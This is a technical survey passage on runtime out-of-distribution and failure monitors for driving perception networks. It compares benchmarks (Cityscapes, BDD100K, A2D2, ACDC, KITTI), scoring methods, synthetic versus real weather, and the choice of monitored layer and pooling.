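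Averaging by step also means that a point on the curve doesn't correspond to a single distance. Step 30 might be a distance of 3 in a Cityscapes image and 13 in a BDD100K image. This could hide a strength of the monitor. If every distance in a badly segmented image were above 10 and every distance in a good one were below 5, a fixed threshold of 6 would reject the whole bad image and keep the whole good one, while the step-by-step method would accept part of both. The published curves are therefore optimistic in that their thresholds adapt to each image, but they may not be an upper limit on how well a fixed threshold could perform.

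A fixed confidence threshold can miss its accuracy target on new datasets, as happened in a study of eye disease. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) used validation data to set a threshold targeting 95% accuracy on photographs of the retina. On the study's own test images, the accepted predictions were 94.7% accurate, with 88% coverage. On two outside datasets, accuracy was 85.0% at 67% coverage and 66.5% at 59% coverage. The classifier rejected a larger share of the outside photographs, but far too few to meet the target.

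*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies this kind of test to a driving object detector that uses laser scans. The researchers choose a threshold in one condition with a statistical method that keeps the risk below a limit with a stated probability, then check whether the limit still holds in another condition. This guarantee covers only data like the calibration data. Under covariate shift, engineers can restore it by giving more weight to calibration examples that are common in the new condition, but they must know how common each kind of input is there, and they don't know this when a car enters an unfamiliar city.

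### When a whole dataset counts as OOD

Henriksson and colleagues use two definitions of OOD. They first treat every dataset except Cityscapes as an outlier set because it differs in country, camera setup or labelling rules. Later, they call a dataset in-distribution if some threshold meets both safety requirements, and OOD if none does. KITTI-360, an outlier set under the first definition, is in-distribution under the second for two of the three networks.

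The later definition is close to the error-based labels that Guérin and colleagues favour, but it gives tens of thousands of frames the same label. When DeepLab with ResNet-101 keeps half the pixels, its risk is 28.59% on BDD100K and 15.24% on A2D2. Both figures exceed the 15% limit, so both datasets count as OOD, but a 16% limit would have made A2D2 in-distribution.

Whether a dataset counts as in-distribution also depends on the network. DeepLab with MobileNet-v2 kept 62.22% of pixels on the training part of KITTI-360 and 46.36% on the validation part. The training part therefore counts as in-distribution and the validation part as OOD, although the same car recorded both in the same city. A better monitor would keep more pixels at 15% risk and could change a dataset's label from OOD to in-distribution, so these labels can't serve as an independent test of the monitor. The researchers acknowledge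 that labeling a whole dataset leaves difficulties with individual images.

### Estimating the mismatch without labels

A vehicle on the road has no labels, so it cannot compute IoU. Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, tested whether an autoencoder's reconstruction quality could be used instead. They trained the autoencoder on the same images as a small, fast segmentation network called ERFNet, then tested both on other datasets.

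They measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The average PSNR was 29.55 dB on the Cityscapes training images and 20.13 dB on KITTI, corresponding to typical pixel errors of about 8 and 25.

Because single images can be odd for harmless reasons, Löhdefink and colleagues compared whole sets. They stored a histogram of the PSNR values from training and measured its earth mover's distance from the histogram of the new images. If the histograms were piles of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counted as the amount moved times the distance. They called the result the domain mismatch. The table sets it beside the loss in mean IoU, measured from the network's score on its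 own training images:

| Trained on | Tested on | Domain mismatch | Loss in mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes validation | 1.31 dB | 14.5 points |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K validation | 8.29 dB | 54.5 points |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 dB | 30.1 points |
| BDD100K | BDD100K validation | 0.51 dB | 4.8 points |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes validation | 0.74 dB | 9.9 points |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.77 dB | 9.7 points |

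The researchers compared the two columns using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Over five image sets, including both training sets, τ was 0.6 for the Cityscapes models and 0.8 for the BDD100K models. They describe the correlation as strong, but one of the five sets is always the model's own training data, where mismatch and loss are both zero by definition. Without that set, τ falls to 0.33 and 0.67. A random ranking of the remaining four sets would match or beat the Cityscapes result three times in eight.

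In this experiment, the earth mover's distance adds almost no information beyond the difference between the two average PSNRs. It matches that difference to within about 0.01 dB in every case, so both give the same ranking.

Löhdefink and colleagues propose an alarm at twice the mismatch of the in-domain validation set, which is 2.62 dB for Cityscapes and 1.02 dB for BDD100K. For the Cityscapes models, the alarm correctly flags BDD100K and KITTI, both of which caused large drops in segmentation performance. For the BDD100K models, it flags KITTI but accepts Cityscapes, although segmentation performance dropped by almost the same amount on each. The researchers derived the rule from these results, so it still needs testing on other datasets.

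KITTI had the largest mismatch in both directions but never the largest loss. The autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, so a different lens or sensor may raise its error even if the segmentation network still recognises the road and cars.

### Place, camera and labelling rules

The three transfers in the study by Henriksson and colleagues each change a different mixture of things:

| Dataset | Place | Camera | Labels |
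|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360 | Karlsruhe, Germany | very wide images, 3.74:1 against 2:1 in Cityscapes | modelled on Cityscapes |
| BDD100K | USA and Israel | varied angles, not all facing forward | same 19 classes |
| A2D2 | southern Germany | image shape closer to Cityscapes, several lenses | 38 classes, some of them finer |

The KITTI-360 results show that a large change in image shape doesn't necessarily cause a large drop in performance when the country and labelling rules stay the same. On BDD100K, performance drops even though the labels match. BDD100K differs from Cityscapes in country, camera angle, weather and time of day, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The change of country probably accounts for some of the loss. *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, includes an example in which a network trained on Cityscapes fails to recognise an American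 traffic sign.

The American and Israeli parts of BDD100K share their labelling rules, and DeepLab with ResNet-101 had nearly the same IoU on both, with a difference of 0.14 points. Both places were new to the network, which was trained on Cityscapes, so the comparison doesn't show how much its IoU drops outside Europe. With MobileNet-v2 the difference was 5.56 points, and the Israeli part contains only 362 images.

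Results on A2D2, a dataset from the carmaker Audi, are the hardest to interpret. Henriksson and colleagues were surprised by the poor results because A2D2 closely resembles Cityscapes, and they suspected the labels. A2D2 has separate classes for normal street and drivable cobblestone, for example, and the team did not merge such classes before scoring. A network trained on Cityscapes may label a cobbled street "road", which is correct under the Cityscapes rules but can count as an error on A2D2. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift, meaning that the labels change while the images stay the same.

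No monitor can detect concept shift from the image, because the image has not changed, but concept shift can still lower the monitor's AUC. If the distance ranks genuine errors above correct pixels with an AUC of 0.9, and an equal number of pixels are "wrong" only because of the labelling rules, the distance will not separate those pixels from correct ones, and their AUC will be about 0.5. The combined AUC is then 0.7, close to the 0.69 on A2D2. The real proportions are unknown, but a disagreement about labels could lower the AUC this much without any failure of the monitor.

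The cameras may be another cause. In the dataset's paper, *A2D2* (2020), Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues report 41,277 labelled images, of which 31,448 come from the front-centre camera. The rest come from five fisheye cameras, including ones that face sideways and backwards. Henriksson and colleagues also list 41,277 images, so almost a quarter of their test set seems to be distorted views unlike anything in Cityscapes. A2D2 also includes motorways, country roads and rain.

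A2D2 may also be a harder dataset than Cityscapes. The PSPNet trained on Cityscapes scored a mean IoU of 82.48% on Cityscapes and 59.38% on A2D2. Geyer and colleagues trained a PSPNet with ResNet-101 on A2D2 itself, after merging its classes to resemble those of Cityscapes, and it reached 71.01%. This suggests that about half of the 23-point gap would remain even if the network had been trained on A2D2, though the estimate is rough because the two studies used different test images and class lists.

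### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers could measure the effect of labels without new recordings by scoring the same predictions on the same A2D2 frames twice, once with the original classes and once with the finer classes merged. Any difference in score would come from the labelling rules alone. Geyer and colleagues had already merged classes this way, and *mDALU* (2020) maps the 38 classes onto another label set. Merging can't correct differences in how annotators drew the edges of objects, so in a stricter test, one team would relabel a few hundred frames from each dataset by the same rules.

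Researchers could test the effect of image shape by cropping Cityscapes images from 2048 × 1024 pixels to 2048 × 548, which matches KITTI-360's proportions and leaves the streets and sensor unchanged. They could test the effect of lens and viewing angle by comparing A2D2's front-centre frames with its front-left and front-right frames from the same drives. Recording the same moment with two cameras mounted on one car would be a cleaner test.

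Measuring the effect of location alone requires images from many cities, all taken with the same camera setup and labelled by the same rules. *ShadowTransfer* holds out one city at a time and uses the same training recipe for each network, so that differences in training aren't mistaken for differences between cities. The same design is possible for driving with Cityscapes, which groups its images by city. Its standard split uses different cities for training and validation, and the three networks in the study by Henriksson and colleagues scored an average of 4.36 IoU points lower on the validation cities than on the training cities. Part of that gap is overfitting, since networks do better on images they have trained on. Testing the networks on held-out images from the training cities would show how much of the gap is due to overfitting.

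Weather and light are easier to control for. BDD100K covers different times of day and weather conditions, so researchers could test only on clear daytime frames and see how much of the performance loss remains. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) keeps the 19 classes fixed while testing Cityscapes networks on Indian streets and in bad weather. Keeping the classes fixed limits which datasets can be used. *U-SEG* (2026), a study of uncertainty in segmentation, uses only two driving datasets, partly because the study required distinct datasets with largely overlapping labels.

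Löhdefink and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K, then did the reverse. The mismatch was 8.29 dB from Cityscapes to BDD100K and 0.74 dB in reverse, although the datasets' cameras, places and labels differ by the same amount in both directions. A likely reason is that BDD100K's varied training images already include scenes much like those in Cityscapes. The difficulty of a transfer therefore depends on how much the training set covers as well as on how different the two datasets are.

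In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) present a later benchmark of more than 700 images, all labelled by one team, from three settings that range from dense city streets to off-road tracks. Their network compares each pixel's features with an average for each known class and marks the pixel as uncertain if none is close enough. In one image, it marks a horse on the road, which is not one of its known classes.

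The method from Williams and colleagues improved on other techniques by up to 10.7% in AUROC and 19.2% in AUPR on the hardest of the three settings. But it was also trained on unlabelled images from the target setting, with a reward for classifying altered copies of an image consistently where it was certain. Henriksson and colleagues' monitor used only Cityscapes images. A manufacturer that can collect video before launching in a new region could use the method from Williams and colleagues, but the method's scores don't measure how a monitor would respond to a region for which it has no images.

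## Synthetic and real bad weather compared in one benchmark

Tests with simulated or painted weather don't show how a monitor would respond to real weather, and tests on other datasets change the streets and the camera as well as the weather. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of monitor on synthetic and real bad weather, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The published paper gives weather results for the best two encoders in each model family. An earlier preprint has the full results in an appendix, and its main weather table matches the published one.

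### A density fitted to pretrained features

The monitor doesn't read the perception network. It passes each frame through a separate image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers called features, and checks how typical those features are of the training images. Keser and colleagues took 19 encoders from four families of vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad image collections so that others can reuse them:

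- CLIP learned to match 400 million internet images with their captions.
- DINO learned from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without using its labels.
- DINOv2 learned in a similar way from a larger collection that includes Cityscapes and ACDC, two of the datasets in this benchmark.
- Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds things described in text.

This design works even if a supplier keeps the perception network secret, but the car has to run a second large network. In the preprint, Keser and colleagues measured 16 frames a second for SwinB, the larger Grounding DINO encoder, and 31 for CLIP's RN50x64, both on a server graphics card. They suggest checking only every few frames if that is too slow.

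They compared five ways of scoring the features. The simplest is the average cosine similarity between the new frame's features $f$ and those of every training frame, where cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A faster version compares $f$ once with the average training features. If all the training features $f_i$ have length 1 and their average is $m$, then

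$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(f, f_i) = \lVert m\rVert \cos(f, m),$$

so both versions rank frames identically and the slow one gains nothing. On the weather images, their results were almost the same. The third method, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around most of the training features and scores a frame by which side it falls on and how far away it is.

A Gaussian mixture model describes the training features as $K$ overlapping clouds, each with its own centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and share of the data $\pi_k$:

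$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

A frame far from every cloud has a low density $p(f)$ and so a high novelty score. With a single cloud, the score ranks frames in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. The model needs a lot of data because one cloud over Grounding DINO's 768 features has 296,064 parameters, and the Cityscapes training set has only 2,975 images.

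A normalizing flow is a neural network $g$ that reshapes the training features until they follow a standard bell curve, for which the density is easy to compute. Every step is reversible, so the density of the original features follows from

$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}(g(f) \mid 0, I)\,\left|\det J_g(f)\right|,$$

where the last factor corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. Suppose there is one feature, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. The flow could be $g(f) = (f-10)/2$. A new value of 14 maps to 2, where the bell curve has a height of 0.054, and the correction factor of 1/2 gives a density of 0.027. A value of 10 has a density of 0.20. In the flow that Keser and colleagues used, each step leaves half of the features unchanged and uses them to decide how to scale and shift the other half. Repeating this lets the flow follow shapes that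 a few clouds would fit badly.

### Why clear ACDC frames count as normal

The preprint's list of datasets gives these pairings:

| Monitor fitted to | ID test frames | OOD test frames | Intended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes training set | Cityscapes validation set | Lost and Found, BRAVO-Synobj | new objects |
| Cityscapes training set | Cityscapes validation set | Foggy Cityscapes, BRAVO-Synrain, BRAVO-Synflare | synthetic fog, rain and lens flare |
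| Cityscapes training set | Cityscapes validation set | Indian Driving Dataset, SegmentMeIfYouCan | new objects and appearance together |
| Clear ACDC training frames | Clear ACDC validation frames | ACDC fog, night, rain and snow | real weather and darkness |

Lost and Found shows real hazards such as lost cargo on German roads. The BRAVO sets are altered Cityscapes images. In BRAVO-Synobj, an image generator repainted part of each scene to add an unusual object. ACDC contains 4,006 real street images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, each paired with a clear-weather image of the same place.

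ACDC was recorded with a different camera and on different streets than Cityscapes, so a monitor fitted only to Cityscapes might flag every ACDC frame, including the clear ones. Adding clear ACDC frames to the training data teaches the monitor to treat that camera and those streets as normal. The ID test set must also include clear ACDC frames. Otherwise the benchmark would compare rainy ACDC frames with clear Cityscapes frames, and a monitor could get a perfect score by detecting the change of camera rather than the rain.

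The descriptions of this step are inconsistent. The preprint's main text describes the clear ACDC frames as "part of" the training and ID sets, which suggests that Keser and colleagues added them to Cityscapes, but its list of datasets says they replaced Cityscapes. The published paper says only that the weather tests, including ACDC, use the same Cityscapes configuration. Read literally, this would mean that the ACDC test does not control for the camera.

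The scores suggest the control was in place. Paired with a flow, DINOv2's ViT-L/14 encoder accepted 67% of the rainy ACDC frames as normal but none of the Indian frames. If only Cityscapes had counted as normal, ACDC's unfamiliar camera and streets would probably have made the rainy frames much easier to detect.

### Fog and rain, synthetic and real

These are the published FPR95 values (the share of shifted frames accepted as normal) for five of the encoders, each with a normalizing flow:

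| Encoder | Light synthetic fog | Dense synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic rain | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 0.36 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

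SwinB detected all the dense synthetic fog and synthetic rain but missed about a third of the real rain. (Another table in the paper gives its synthetic-rain figure as 0.02.) RN50x64 showed the opposite pattern for fog and snow, missing 67% of the frames with light synthetic fog but only 4% of those with real fog and 3% of those with real snow. Comparing light fog with snow is not quite fair, because snow changes a scene much more, but RN50x64 also detected real fog better than dense synthetic fog. For rain, like SwinB, it did worse on the real images.

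The strength of the fog affects how serious a miss is. The paper labels its two fog levels 0.05 and 0.2, but these probably stand for 0.005 and 0.02, since Foggy Cityscapes comes with fog densities $\beta$ of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At 0.005, 61% of the light from a car 100 metres away still reaches the camera, compared with 14% at 0.02. A perception network may work normally in the lighter fog, in which case failing to detect that fog would do little harm.

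The two rain sets also differ in content, since BRAVO-Synrain has drops on the lens, while the preprint's appendix describes ACDC's rain images as scenes after rain, with wet roads and leftover moisture. SwinB's results of 0 and 0.35 therefore don't show that real rain is harder to detect than synthetic rain. Real drops on a lens might be just as easy to detect as synthetic ones.

Keser and colleagues suggest that the encoders are more sensitive to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. SwinB's rain results fit this, but RN50x64 accepted 47% of the images with lens flare, which is a disturbance at the camera, and almost none of the images with snow.

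Synthetic scores that are too high or too low can still help a manufacturer choose an encoder, as long as they rank the encoders correctly. For the eight encoders in the published table, each paired with a flow, Kendall's τ between the rankings on dense synthetic fog and real fog is 0.43. A random ordering of eight encoders would agree at least this well about 9% of the time. For rain, τ is only 0.15 for these eight encoders and 0.16 for all 19 in the preprint, so the synthetic ranking barely predicts the real one.

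The weak agreement on rain comes largely from differences between model families. DINO's four transformer encoders accepted at most 3% of the synthetic rain frames, fewer than any CLIP encoder. They accepted 52% to 68% of the real rain frames, while the eight CLIP encoders accepted 18% to 25%. A manufacturer that relied on BRAVO-Synrain could choose DINO's ViT-B/8 for its perfect score and get a monitor that misses more than half of the rain frames in ACDC.

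The best scoring method also depends on the encoder and the weather. The published weather table covers only the mixture and the flow, which Keser and colleagues describe as the strongest methods. But in the preprint's appendix, the lowest FPR95 on real rain is 0.14, from RN50x64 with the one-class SVM. The same encoder has 0.26 with the mixture and 0.22 with the flow. Average similarity does better than the flow at night with CLIP's RN50x4 (0.07 against 0.34), but worse on snow with SwinB (0.59 against 0.04).

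With 19 encoders and five methods, there are 95 combinations, and the best one on any small test set will win partly by luck. According to the preprint's text, the OOD frames come from ACDC's validation set, which has about 100 images for each condition. With 100 images, an observed rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 45%. The difference between Grounding DINO's two encoders on real rain, 0.34 and 0.35, is therefore meaningless, but the gap between the DINO transformers and CLIP is too large to be sampling error.

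ACDC's pairs would allow a cleaner comparison if researchers added synthetic fog or wet roads to its clear images and tested them beside the real bad-weather images from the same places, using the same fitted monitor and ID frames. The camera and streets would then match, although the traffic would still differ between visits. The test would need separate real images with drops on the lens, because drops affect the image differently than a wet road does.

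### Monitors that read the segmentation network

Keser and colleagues also tested seven existing detectors that read a segmentation network instead of a separate encoder. The network was DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on Cityscapes. Energy, one of the seven, uses the raw score $z_c$ that the network gives each class $c$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

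Familiar inputs should produce high class scores and so a low energy. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to push its output towards equal probability for every class. These are the AUROCs for both, with three of the encoder-based monitors:

| Monitor | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
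| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GradNorm was nearly perfect on synthetic weather but slightly worse than chance on inserted objects. Keser and colleagues think it responds more to changes across the whole image than to a single new object. Energy was no better than chance on anything. Its designers intended it for classifiers that label a whole image, whereas a segmentation network produces a set of scores for every pixel, about two million at full Cityscapes resolution. Averaging over all the pixels could hide the effect of a box on the road, but it wouldn't explain the failure in fog, which covers most of the frame.

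SwinB did best overall, but the table doesn't show that foundation models are generally better at detecting weather. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored lower on fog and rain than both GradNorm and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, though it scored higher than both on the two object tests. The comparison leaves out ACDC, so GradNorm's 0.98 applies only to synthetic fog. The rankings for rain carry over poorly to real images, so that score is weak evidence of how GradNorm would perform in real weather.

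SwinB's 0.99 on inserted objects may partly reflect traces left by the image generator, similar to those left by corruption filters. Researchers could test this by having the generator repaint a patch of road as ordinary road. A later benchmark, *AD4AD* (2026), tests eight visual anomaly detectors on AnoVox, a road-anomaly dataset. It is relevant to the object tests but doesn't compare synthetic and real weather.

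### Indian streets

The Indian Driving Dataset covers city, rural and motorway scenes across India. With a flow, six of the eight encoders in the preprint's main results had an FPR95 of 0 on this dataset, and the two DINO encoders had 0.26 and 0.07. Keser and colleagues expected high scores because new objects and a new appearance together move the images further from the training data.

However, country, camera and content all change at once, so these scores can't show which of them the monitor detected. DINOv2's ViT-L/14 accepted 70% of the dense synthetic fog but none of the Indian frames, so a perfect score here doesn't mean that an encoder detects bad weather well. Applying the ACDC approach here, by adding ordinary Indian frames to the training and ID sets, would show whether the monitor could still pick out unusual scenes once the country and camera were familiar.

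### Keeping only the most familiar frames

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the novelty score is related to mistakes in perception. They ranked the Indian test frames by how familiar they looked to SwinB with a flow, then kept the most familiar 75%, 50% or 25%. On each group, they measured the mean IoU of three DeepLabv3+ networks trained on Cityscapes:

| Frames kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
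|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

All three networks improved at every step, even though the monitor had no access to them. Familiarity therefore gives some information about where the networks fail, which the perfect FPR95 on Indian frames could not show.

Gaining 5.8 points with ResNet-50 meant discarding three quarters of the frames. If mean IoU were a simple average over frames, the discarded ones would have scored about 41.6%, only eight points below those the monitor kept. Mean IoU isn't calculated exactly this way, but the estimate suggests that the monitor rejected many frames on which the network did almost as well. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 gained 2.27 points without discarding any frames, twice the gain from filtering out a quarter of them.

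The gain is smaller on the paper's other measure, mean class accuracy, which is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Mean class accuracy rose from 62.84% to 65.19% for ResNet-50, but for the other two networks it was slightly lower with 25% of the frames than with 50%.

The filtering levels also don't match the threshold used for the FPR95 results. SwinB with a flow had an FPR95 of 0 on the Indian frames, so at a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes frames, it would reject practically all the Indian ones, and a car using that threshold in India would hardly ever drive itself. To keep a quarter of them, an engineer would have to set a much looser threshold using scores from Indian images.

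In the preprint, Keser and colleagues acknowledge that simply removing the rejected frames assumes a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable backup driver. For later work, they suggest options such as stopping the vehicle or passing difficult frames to a larger model.

The preprint also reports using a few ID and OOD samples to set the alarm threshold, which doesn't affect the published AUROC and FPR95 values. The paper calls the method unsupervised, but this is true only of the novelty score, because the alarm also relies on examples of shifted images, like those in some of the tuning sets that Dang and colleagues compared.

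The filtering test does not include a comparison with a monitor that uses the segmentation network's own output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) made such a comparison for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The best Gaussian mixture, fitted to LaneSegNet's internal features, predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.73. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 16% of the frames. The average error was 0.47 metres on the remaining frames and 0.50 metres over all frames.

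A monitor that used only the predicted lanes reached 0.83. Advani and colleagues trained it on examples of failure, which gave it an advantage over the mixture, whose score used no such examples. But a monitor trained on the same kind of examples using the internal features reached only 0.78. These results don't replicate the filtering test, because LaneSegNet's task is different and the mixture didn't use a foundation model. They are still a reason to repeat that test with the segmentation network's own confidence as the score. If that raised mean IoU at least as much at the same coverage, the second large network would be hard to justify for this purpose.

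## How results change with the layer and the task monitored

Some monitors, including some of those for LaneSegNet, use a perception network's internal features, which can be taken from any layer. Moving a monitor to another layer can lower its AUROC from nearly perfect to chance, even with the same frames, network and scoring method. A benchmark score therefore applies to a monitor at a particular layer of a particular network, and its meaning also depends on the network's task.

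### What each layer keeps

The early layers of an image network respond to small patches and preserve edges, texture, brightness and sensor noise. Later layers combine larger areas, and training leads them to keep what the task needs. A detector that has to find cars at noon and at dusk makes fewer mistakes if its later layers respond the same way to both, so training tends to remove the difference in light. A monitor that reads those layers may then be unable to detect that the light has changed.

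Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ on frame $x$. In a simple chain of layers, two frames that look identical to one layer also look identical to the next:

$$h_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x') \;\Rightarrow\; h_{\ell+1}(x) = h_{\ell+1}(x').$$

The reverse doesn't hold. A shift that is visible in a late layer must therefore be present in some form in every earlier one. (Skip connections, which carry early activations directly to a much later layer, are an exception.)

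This might suggest that the earliest layer is always the best one to monitor. However, early layers also contain everything else that varies between ordinary frames, such as shadows, house fronts and road markings, and a simple novelty score can't separate these from the shift. If a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ on normal frames, and fog raises its average by $\Delta$ without changing the spread, then using that feature as the novelty score gives

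$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Suppose fog raises an early feature by 5, but that feature has a standard deviation of 10 across normal streets. The AUROC is 0.64. A late feature that rises by only 2 but has a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.92. If training had made the late layer almost insensitive to fog, so that the rise was 0.2, the AUROC would be 0.56.

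Tests on image classifiers show that the best layer to monitor can vary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) monitored several layers of a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder that represents the activations with a few active features, then compared a new image's features with the average for its predicted class. Artificially corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones in the final layer but separated more clearly in layers 4 and 7.

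Covariate shift is not always easiest to detect in early layers, nor semantic shift in late ones. The final layer worked best for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, while earlier layers worked better for a set of texture images that the researchers count as semantic shift. Their method performed better on every test set when it combined several layers than when it used the final layer alone, but adding intermediate layers sometimes reduced the performance of a rival method based on the Mahalanobis distance.

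### Pooling a feature map into one vector

A convolutional layer produces a feature map, a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. ResNet-50, a common image network, turns a full-size Cityscapes frame into 256 channels of 512 × 256 positions after its first stage, and 2,048 channels of 64 × 32 positions after its last. The first map contains about 34 million numbers and the last about 4 million.

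Most novelty scores can't handle that many. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) timed the problem in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*. With 1,000 samples, estimating the covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis distance took 69 seconds for 10,000 features and 109 minutes for 20,000. Researchers therefore compress the map first, which they call pooling. The most common method, global average pooling, keeps only the average of each channel. For channel $c$, with activations $A_c(i,j)$ on a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, it gives

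$$v_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_c(i,j).$$

The average discards where a channel's values occur and how they are spread. A channel with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with four values of 1, although their maximums are 4 and 1. A small, strong response to an unfamiliar object can therefore have the same average as a weak response across the whole street.

Averaging can also hide sensor noise. If the noise is independent at each position and averages to zero, averaging a channel over all positions shrinks it by the square root of their number, or about 360-fold in ResNet-50's first stage and 45-fold in its last. Early layers may contain the clearest trace of a noisy sensor, but average pooling would remove most of it. The ReLU complicates this because it cuts off negative values, so the noise no longer averages to zero. Each channel's standard deviation would keep more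 of the evidence than its average.

Some methods also rescale the pooled vector. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) scales each layer's vector to length 1 before joining the layers, so that a layer with large activations doesn't dominate. But if haze halved every activation in a layer, the rescaled vector would be the same as on a clear day.

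Two papers can therefore report results for "the last layer" even though their monitors received quite different inputs. A fair comparison of layers needs the same pooling method for every layer. Ideally, it should be repeated with other pooling methods, because one that works well on a late layer may work poorly on an early one.

### Missed objects in laser scans

Monitors for camera-based object detectors have mostly read the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features before other layers draw boxes. Cheng and colleagues also chose layers close to the output, to record high-level features. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) tested whether reading the last layer also suits detectors that work on laser scans. Such scans are sparse, and far fewer than 1% of the values in the last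 layer's activation map were above zero.

Their monitor predicts whether the detector has missed an object. The results therefore concern detection errors and not shift as such, and the study has no ID and OOD frames. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run a detector that has already been trained. The researchers used PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 drives.
2. Label a frame "error" if any real object has no predicted box that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.7.
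3. Save the activations at three points: the processed scan that enters the backbone, a middle layer and the last layer.
4. Train a second network, ResNet18, to predict the label from one of these inputs or from all three together.

To combine the three inputs, the researchers used average pooling to bring the maps to the same size, which loses some detail. They also adapted an older method that keeps only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each last-layer channel. These are the results, with the processing costs measured on KITTI:

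| Monitor's input | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, nuScenes | Operations per frame | Time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed scan | 0.842 | 0.920 | 36.3 billion | 54 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 3.7 billion | 9 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.6 billion | 5 ms |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.6 billion | 5 ms |
| Last-layer statistics | 0.600 | 0.732 | not given | not given |

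The best earlier input beat the last layer by about 0.04 on both datasets. The middle layer seems the most practical choice, since it came within 0.005 of the best result on KITTI, had the best result on nuScenes and needed a tenth as many operations as the processed scan. The combination didn't beat the middle layer on either dataset, so its advantage is that it needs less computation.

The timings start when the backbone finishes. In a vehicle, a monitor that reads the processed scan could start sooner, so it might add less than 54 milliseconds of delay.

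The monitors also differ at their actual alarm thresholds, which AUROC doesn't show. On KITTI, the last-layer monitor caught 81% of the error frames but flagged 37% of the good ones, while the processed-scan monitor caught 75% and flagged 22%. A manufacturer that cared only about missed errors might prefer the last-layer monitor at these thresholds, although different ones could change that.

In the last row of the table, using pooled statistics instead of full last-layer maps lowered the AUROC by 0.20 on KITTI and 0.16 on nuScenes, so pooling may matter more than the layer. But the older method, which uses these statistics, also has a simpler classifier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Giving the same classifier pooled activations from all three points would isolate the effect of pooling.

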